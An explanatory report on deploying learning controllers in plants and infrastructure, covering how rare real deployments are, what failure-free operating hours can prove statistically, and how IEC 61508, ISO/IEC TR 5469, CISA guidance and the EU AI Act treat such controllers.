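Evidence from other kinds of infrastructure is thinner. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of a voltage controller called Grid Mind in tens of thousands of scenarios, all on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard model of a power grid. A real grid has thousands of connection points and far more ways to fail.

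Water research has often stopped short of control. Donâncio and colleagues started from a real waterworks, but they released a simulator and a record of how its staff ran the pumps. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) is about learning to make predictions for water treatment while the plant runs. Prediction is a reasonable place to start because it can help an operator notice trouble without giving the software any power to cause it.

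Each turbine in a wind farm slows the wind for those behind it, so a controller could raise the farm's total output by adjusting the turbines together. But a new learner would at first produce less power than the existing controls, which is an economic obstacle to deploying it. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations* (2026) estimates that on a real farm this phase could last years, and calls direct deployment infeasible for that reason. It proposes starting the learner from existing engineering models.

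### How rare real deployments are

Published studies of learning controllers greatly outnumber plants that use them. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues cite eight earlier papers that applied online reinforcement learning to data-centre cooling and say that all of them tested it only in simulation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found few deployments in any field that met its criteria, because many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on previously recorded data. Most of the cases it accepts are digital, such as recommending videos or bidding for advertisements. BCOOLER is the only industrial plant controller in its table of confirmed deployments.

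The survey's list is incomplete because it has no entry for a chemical plant, but its standard of proof is still useful. That standard requires documentation of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards and fallbacks it had, and how its effects were measured. ENEOS and Yokogawa document the first three fairly well. For the last, they report only one comparison with manual control, without the data or method needed to check it.

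The survey also found that careful live comparisons tend to show smaller gains. On digital platforms with good existing systems, the improvement is typically one or two per cent, whereas simulations and tests on old data report tens of per cent or more. Plants may have more room for improvement than advertising auctions, so this doesn't refute the larger figures in the table. But a trial on part of a site can exaggerate the gains, as *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) reports. For example, a controller could reduce heating on one floor by letting it cool, while warmth leaks in from the floors above and below, which then need more heating.

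### What hours without failure can prove

Savings don't show how often a controller fails. For that, the useful figure is the number of hours it has run, and there is a simple way to convert hours without failure into a limit on the failure rate. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

Setting the probability of a clean record to 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound.

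| Record without a failure | Hours | Upper bound (failures an hour) | The same rate in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ENEOS run | 840 | 0.0036 | One every 12 days |
| Commercial data-centre experiments | 2,000 | 0.0015 | One every 4 weeks |
| Four years of continuous service | 35,000 | 0.000086 | One every 16 months |
| 34 years of continuous service | 300,000 | 0.00001 | One every 11 years |

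The 35 days that Yokogawa announced as a world first are thus statistically compatible with an average of one failure every 12 days. The true rate may have been far lower, or even zero, but the run alone couldn't show that. Four years without a failure is a much better record, but it still can't exclude an average of one every 16 months. Showing a rate of 0.00001 failures an hour by this method would take about 34 years without a failure. That rate is the upper limit of the lowest safety integrity level for a protective function in continuous use.

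A clean record is strong evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence against rare ones. If the ENEOS controller upset the column once a month on average, its chance of running for four years without an upset would be *e*⁻⁴⁸, which is effectively zero. If it caused a serious accident once every ten years on average, its chance of a clean four years would be *e*⁻⁰·⁴, or 67 per cent. The record is therefore convincing evidence that the controller can handle the problems that used to keep the operators busy, such as swings in the liquid level, but it is little help in judging whether the controller has made a fire or a toxic release more or less likely.

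Yokogawa says the controller improved safety by removing manual inputs, which reduces human error and stress. This is plausible for a job that needed attention every 15 minutes, day and night, but testing the claim would require the number of errors and near misses under manual control. Without those figures, a clean record can't show that the controller was safer than the people it replaced, because they may have had a clean record too.

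### When the bound does not apply

The calculation assumes constant conditions. The first ENEOS run took place in January and February, so it included no summer days, though the following year did. But a condition that arises once in ten years, such as a badly contaminated feed, has only a 33 per cent chance of arising in any given four years. A controller that would fail every time it met that condition would therefore probably still have a clean record after four years.

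The bound on the failure rate also assumes that the policy stays the same. The count of safe hours should restart from zero for each new version unless engineers can show that the change was harmless. If a plant installs a new version every year, each version runs for at most about 8,800 hours, and its bound never falls below three failures a year. Google's controller improved as it received more data, so its nine-month record can't come from a single unchanged policy.

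Operators might try to collect hours faster by pooling many sites, but 34 columns could accumulate 34 years of experience in one year only if they were identical. Real columns differ in their feeds, equipment and staff, and a controller tuned for one may work badly on another. Identical software can also share a hidden fault, which would go undetected at all 34 plants in a mild year if the condition that triggers it never occurred.

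The last assumption is that someone notices and records every failure. The ENEOS reports count manual takeovers, products outside specification and problems related to the model. A pressure rise that an alarm caught in time or an upset that staff blamed on a sensor might fit none of these categories. If people record only a fraction *q* of failures, the bound rises to 3/(*qn*). If they miss half, four years with no recorded failures would be compatible with an average of one failure every eight months.

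Forgetting one failure also changes the result. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n* after a single failure, instead of 3/*n* after none. For four years of service, this raises the bound from one failure every 16 months to one every 10 months.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Even if every plant counts its failures accurately, the published results can mislead readers about the technology, because companies choose which trials to announce. Suppose 20 plants each test a controller for 840 hours, and its true failure rate is one in 840 hours. Each plant has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure, so about seven will see none. If only those seven publish, readers will see 5,880 hours without a failure and calculate an upper bound of 0.0005 failures an hour, which is less than half the true rate.

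Nobody knows how many industrial trials have failed without being reported. Vendors have a reason to stay silent about failures, and so do plant owners who worry about customers, insurers or regulators. Universities have less to lose from reporting a failure at a test plant, which may be why the disappointing trial at the ETA Research Factory was published. The accounts of the ENEOS and Fadhili projects could be accurate even though companies sponsored them, but they don't show how often such projects succeed, because companies would publish successes like these even if most projects failed.

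This bias affects general claims more than claims about a particular plant. The owner of the Yokkaichi column can examine its full records and doesn't need to guess what happened elsewhere. Someone deciding whether to install a similar controller on a different column has only the published successes, and should give them less weight.

### Whose success it is

Every directly controlled plant in the table had some protection outside the learned policy or people able to intervene, so a clean record belongs to the whole arrangement. As with the tank's shut-off valve, the accident rate is *p*λ, where λ is now the hourly rate of dangerous commands and *p* is the fraction that the protection independently misses. A record of *n* hours without accidents then gives

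$$p\lambda \le \frac{3}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda \le \frac{3}{pn}$$

Suppose the protection misses one dangerous command in a hundred. Four years without an accident would then be compatible with the learning controller issuing about 75 dangerous commands a year, or one every five days. Managers who credited the controller with the whole record might think it safe to remove a limit or an interlock, and dangerous commands that it had been blocking would soon get through. At Yokkaichi, one employee put the reliability of the current model at 100 per cent. No record of successful operation could support that figure, and using it to decide how much protection to keep would be dangerous.

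The same formula shows how operators could get useful evidence in much less than 34 years. If engineers already have good reason to believe that the protection misses no more than one dangerous command in a hundred, a total accident rate of 0.00001 an hour requires the controller to issue no more than one dangerous command in 1,000 hours. About 3,000 hours, or roughly four months, without a dangerous command would demonstrate that. The argument depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, and it fails if one fault can disable the controller and the protection together. It also requires staff to count every command that a limit blocked, every alarm, every automatic handover and every time an operator stepped in, instead of waiting for accidents.

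Gamble and Gao describe automatic handover as one of Google's safeguards but don't say how often it occurred. The public accounts of the Yokkaichi column likewise don't say how many alarms, interlock trips or commands that reached the fixed limits there were. Operators could easily publish these counts, since control systems already log most of these events. An outside engineer would learn more about the learned policy from them than from another year without an accident.

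## What safety standards, regulators and law require

An engineer who wants to install a learning controller may have to convince a safety assessor, a sector regulator and, in the European Union, the authority that enforces the AI Act. None of them can judge the controller by reading its weights. Most of their rules depend on whether anyone relies on the controller to keep people safe, so the same neural network can be fairly easy to approve in one part of a plant and nearly impossible in another.

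### How IEC 61508 treats software

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, derives from it. Both standards treat hardware failures differently from software failures. Hardware wears out at random, so engineers can estimate how often a relay or a valve will fail. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying or designing it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a voting draft of the standard's next edition, states that it is generally impossible to put a probability on such mistakes. Engineers may still claim an integrity level for a safety function if they meet all the standard's requirements, which cover specification, design, testing and independent assessment.

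A trained network fits this scheme badly. Its behaviour comes from data, so an assessor has no written specification to trace to a particular weight.

The 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence in a table of software techniques, using the term for software that works out how to correct a fault. The table gives no recommendation for or against the technique at safety integrity level 1, and marks it "not recommended" at levels 2, 3 and 4. An engineer can still use it by justifying it in the safety plan and getting the assessor's agreement. The entry does not apply to an optimiser outside the safety system.

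### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in much more detail. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted its text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report's example classification scheme sorts AI by usage level, which is what the AI does in the plant, and by technology class, which is how far existing safety methods apply to it. The tank examples below are invented.

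| Usage level | What the AI does | Example on the tank | May it learn in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in the safety system | A network closes the shut-off valve | No |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making its decisions | A network checks the level sensor for faults | No |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a function that can decide automatically | A tool writes the code that trips the valve | No |
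| B2 | Helps engineers develop a function that cannot | A tool writes the code for an alarm display | No |
| C | Has an indirect effect on the safety function from outside it | An optimiser changes how often the valve must close | No |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because engineers have segregated it | A demand forecaster runs on an isolated computer | Yes |

A component is in class I if engineers can develop and review it with existing functional-safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and tests to compensate. In class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. One controller can contain components from different classes. The C++ library that multiplies a network's weights may be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

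TR 5469 offers no known way to justify a class III component at levels A1 to C. The class doesn't matter at level D, because the segregation provides the safety. TR 5469 also bans learning in service at level C, which is perhaps its most important rule for plant controllers. Its example of level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and a setpoint optimiser can easily do that. A controller that retrains every night therefore doesn't fit the scheme unless its owner can show that it belongs at level D.

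### The new editions

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for AI within a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and for AI that helps design safety functions. Part 3, which will give worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

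The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to these documents. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* covers class I software directly and class II software in combination with TS 22440. For class III, it includes only a note that integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, the software part, is less clear because it names all three classes in what looks like an unfinished sentence. That wording does not establish that class III software is approved.

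The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Part 1 is still in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the edition. The software part will add requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change). Until the new edition is published, assessors have only drafts, a guidance report and the 2010 edition, which barely mentions AI.

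### One network in two places

Suppose a neural network reads the tank's level, the inflow, the time and a demand forecast. An operator could use it to choose the hourly setpoint, while a separate sensor and logic control the shut-off valve. Or the operator could use the network to control when that valve closes.

When the network is used as a setpoint optimiser, the safety argument can't rely on it working correctly and has to rest on the shut-off valve. The engineer needs to know only how often the valve might have to act. IEC 61511 doesn't allow an operator to assume that an ordinary control system will cause dangerous demands on the safety system less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in 11 years, unless the control system itself meets the standard.

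This can change even if the optimiser works perfectly. Suppose the inlet valve sticks fully open while the town draws no water, so the level rises by a metre an hour. It would reach the 9.5-metre trip point in two and a half hours from a setpoint of 7 metres, but in one hour from a setpoint of 8.5 metres. A worker who inspects the tank every two hours and can close a hand valve would always arrive in time with the lower setpoint, but only half the time with the higher one. If the optimiser raises the setpoint from 7 to 8.5 metres, half of these faults would place a demand on the shut-off valve, where none did before. The optimiser is therefore at usage level C, even though it never issued a forbidden command.

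The engineer can deal with this without understanding the network, by assuming that the tank always sits at its highest permitted setpoint of 8.5 metres and counting every stuck inlet valve as a demand on the shut-off system. If that system is reliable enough for the resulting demand rate, no setpoint the network chooses can make overflows from this fault more frequent than the calculation allows, even after retraining. The calculation also gives the operator a reasonable argument for treating the optimiser as level D, although an assessor might object that the optimiser still affects the valve's workload.

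Inside the safety function, the same network is at level A1, and its mistakes can directly cause an overflow. At integrity level 2, it may miss at most one demand in 100. It would have to pass about 300 independent tests in a row to show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone. Level 3 would require about 3,000. Real demands might come once in ten years, so nearly all the tests would be simulated, and they would have to represent emergencies the plant has never had. The engineers would also have to repeat the tests whenever the weights changed.

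Passing the tests would still not satisfy the standard, which also requires a sound development process. The tank would also lose its independent protection against the network's mistakes, because the network would now be part of the equipment that could have caught them. A float switch can do the same job with one comparison.

The case for AI in protection is better where no simple instrument can measure the danger. For example, a network might recognise from a pump's vibration that its casing is about to crack. Engineers could let the network stop the pump early while leaving the ordinary pressure trip in place. If the network missed the warning, the plant would be no worse protected than before, though a false alarm could cut off the town's water. TR 5469 assigns level C to AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical to keeping risk acceptable.

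### Guidance from the cybersecurity agencies

On 3 December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published their guidance on AI in operational technology with seven partner agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Under the second, operators should check whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI.

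The agencies warn that a model can drift, becoming less accurate because the plant produces data unlike its training data, as can happen after a change to the production process. They recommend safe operating bounds, logs of the AI's inputs and outputs, and thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI.

They want points at which a person can intervene when AI is changing the control logic. Crossing a safety threshold or disagreeing with another sensor could trigger a pause for this. They also worry that staff will forget how to run the plant by hand, and suggest training them to check the AI's output against vibration, temperature and their own senses. An operator who has not controlled a column manually for four years may be a poor fallback, even if the switch to manual control works.

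In their advice on fail-safe design, the agencies assume that AI always adds new ways for a plant to fail. They therefore advise operators to document how to bypass or replace the AI, and to include this in existing safety procedures and incident plans. They also advise operators to ask suppliers for control over when AI features are on, and to ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection.

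The agencies separate predictive machine learning from large language models partly because a language model can produce a plausible but false answer. Its output is also usually somewhat random by design, so the same question can produce different answers. A frozen setpoint policy normally gives the same command for the same measurements, which makes it easier to test, though it can be consistently wrong.

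The guidance is voluntary and more useful for forecasting tools than for controllers. Its main worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and its example of monitoring is a maintenance system that can read plant data but not change anything. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards are mostly written for office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards infrastructure requires. They leave the operator and the functional-safety assessor to make the detailed case for closed-loop control.

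### The EU's category for critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A component counts as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

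The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as its example of a high-risk system. This example is easy to classify because the AI has a direct safety function.

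Optimisers are harder to classify. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission usually places a home efficiency optimiser outside the high-risk category if its failure would cause only discomfort or a larger bill. But an optimiser that adjusts combustion in a gas appliance is high-risk, even if its supplier describes it as an energy saver, because a failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion.

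These examples come from the Act's separate route for regulated products, but the definition of a safety component is the same. That definition suggests the following for the kinds of controller in this field.

| Controller | Is the sector listed? | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Network that closes the town tank's shut-off valve | Yes, water | High-risk |
| Tank setpoint optimiser with an independent shut-off valve | Yes, water | Depends on whether the protection counts |
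| Optimiser that sets pressure in a public gas network | Yes, gas | High-risk if a failure could endanger people |
| Chiller controller in an office building | No | Outside this category |
| Valve controller on a distillation column | No, chemicals are not listed | Outside this category |

The definition doesn't say whether to judge the tank optimiser's failure with the independent valve working or without it. The failure can endanger people if nothing else stops the overflow, but the valve is there to stop it. Counting the valve fits safety engineers' ordinary practice. Ignoring it would bring many more controllers under the definition, though McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the draft's infrastructure category as narrow, with several conditions that must all be met.

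It is odd that a law about risk omits chemicals, since a distillation column can hold far more dangerous material than a water tank. A chemical plant's controller could still be high-risk through the product route, if it is a safety component of machinery or pressure equipment that needs outside approval. Other laws on major accidents also apply to chemical plants, whatever controller they use.

A high-risk system remains high-risk even when a person oversees it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission regards human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. A supplier also can't avoid the classification by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess together any parts that serve a high-risk purpose.

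The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout development, document it, assess whether it complies, and register it. For infrastructure, the supplier normally does this assessment itself. The plant operator must assign competent people to oversee the system, follow its instructions for use, and keep its logs. An operator that substantially modifies a supplier's controller can legally become the provider and take on the supplier's duties, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). An operator can also become the provider by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk job, such as asking a language model to decide when the tank's protection should trip.

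These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that suppliers could follow to show compliance. In May 2026, only three of these standards were out for public comment as drafts. Systems in service before the deadline are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so the Act will apply to many existing controllers only gradually.

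### Nuclear, electricity and process-safety regulators

Nuclear regulators have discussed AI more specifically than most other regulators. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American regulators jointly advised designers to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious its failure would be. By these criteria, a network that recommends maintenance would raise less concern than one that moves control rods, even if both used the same software.

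Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency also ran a regulatory sandbox, in which developers and regulators explore a new technology together before anyone applies for approval, and published the outcomes in 2023. The pilot examined how developers might justify proposed uses of AI. It didn't put a learned controller in charge of a reactor, so it is useful for preparing a safety case but provides no operating hours from which to estimate a failure rate. The EU's AI Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where a supplier could settle questions such as the status of the tank optimiser before installing it.

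In North America, the reliability body NERC sets binding rules for the high-voltage grid. Its staffing standard requires grid control rooms to have certified human operators, so a learning controller can't replace the person responsible for real-time decisions. It still allows software to act faster than that person can follow, as much of the grid's protection already does.

OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, requires plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to complete a written review before any change to technology, equipment or procedures, except a like-for-like replacement. The rule dates from 1992 and doesn't mention retrained policies. A policy that retrains nightly would need 365 reviews a year if each new set of weights counts as a change, but none if each set counts as a like-for-like replacement.

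### Where the rules leave gaps

The AI Act is more explicit about updates. A later change requires a new assessment if the supplier didn't plan for it and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the supplier defined and documented them in the original assessment. A supplier might therefore write that its controller retrains every night on plant data, and claim that the first approval covers every later policy. The Act is much looser than TR 5469, which allows learning in service only when the AI can't affect the safety function.

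How well engineers can check future changes in advance depends on how precisely the authorities make suppliers describe them. For example, engineers can check the range of controllers defined by "the gain may vary between 2 and 10", but "the policy retrains nightly" could cover almost anything unless the supplier also commits to an update gate with fixed tests.

Incident reporting begins too late to reveal most problems with a learned policy. Under the AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within 15 days, or within two days for a disruption of that kind. A blackout that ends within a day is serious, but a supplier could argue that it was not irreversible. NERC also requires a report when, for example, a large utility loses 300 megawatts or more of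 customer demand, whatever controlled the equipment.

OSHA's rule is better in that it requires plants to investigate events that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, even if none occurred. But the findings mostly stay inside the company, and the rule might not cover a dangerous setpoint that a PLC rejected. None of these rules would routinely give another plant the record of blocked commands and automatic handovers that it needs to judge a similar controller.

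The most important gap for narrow controllers concerns optimisers that nobody classifies as safety equipment. Under the AI Act, a component counts as a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would be dangerous. An optimiser that keeps the tank at 8.5 metres to save money has no safety function, but even without failing it can double or triple the number of times the shut-off valve has to act. The Act's definition does not clearly cover this kind of harm.

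IEC 61511 requires operators to compare the actual demand rate with the rate they assumed when they chose the integrity level. But demands are usually too rare for that comparison to reveal a change quickly. An assessor would learn more by asking for a new calculation before the optimiser starts, using the highest setpoint the PLC permits instead of the average level under the old controller.
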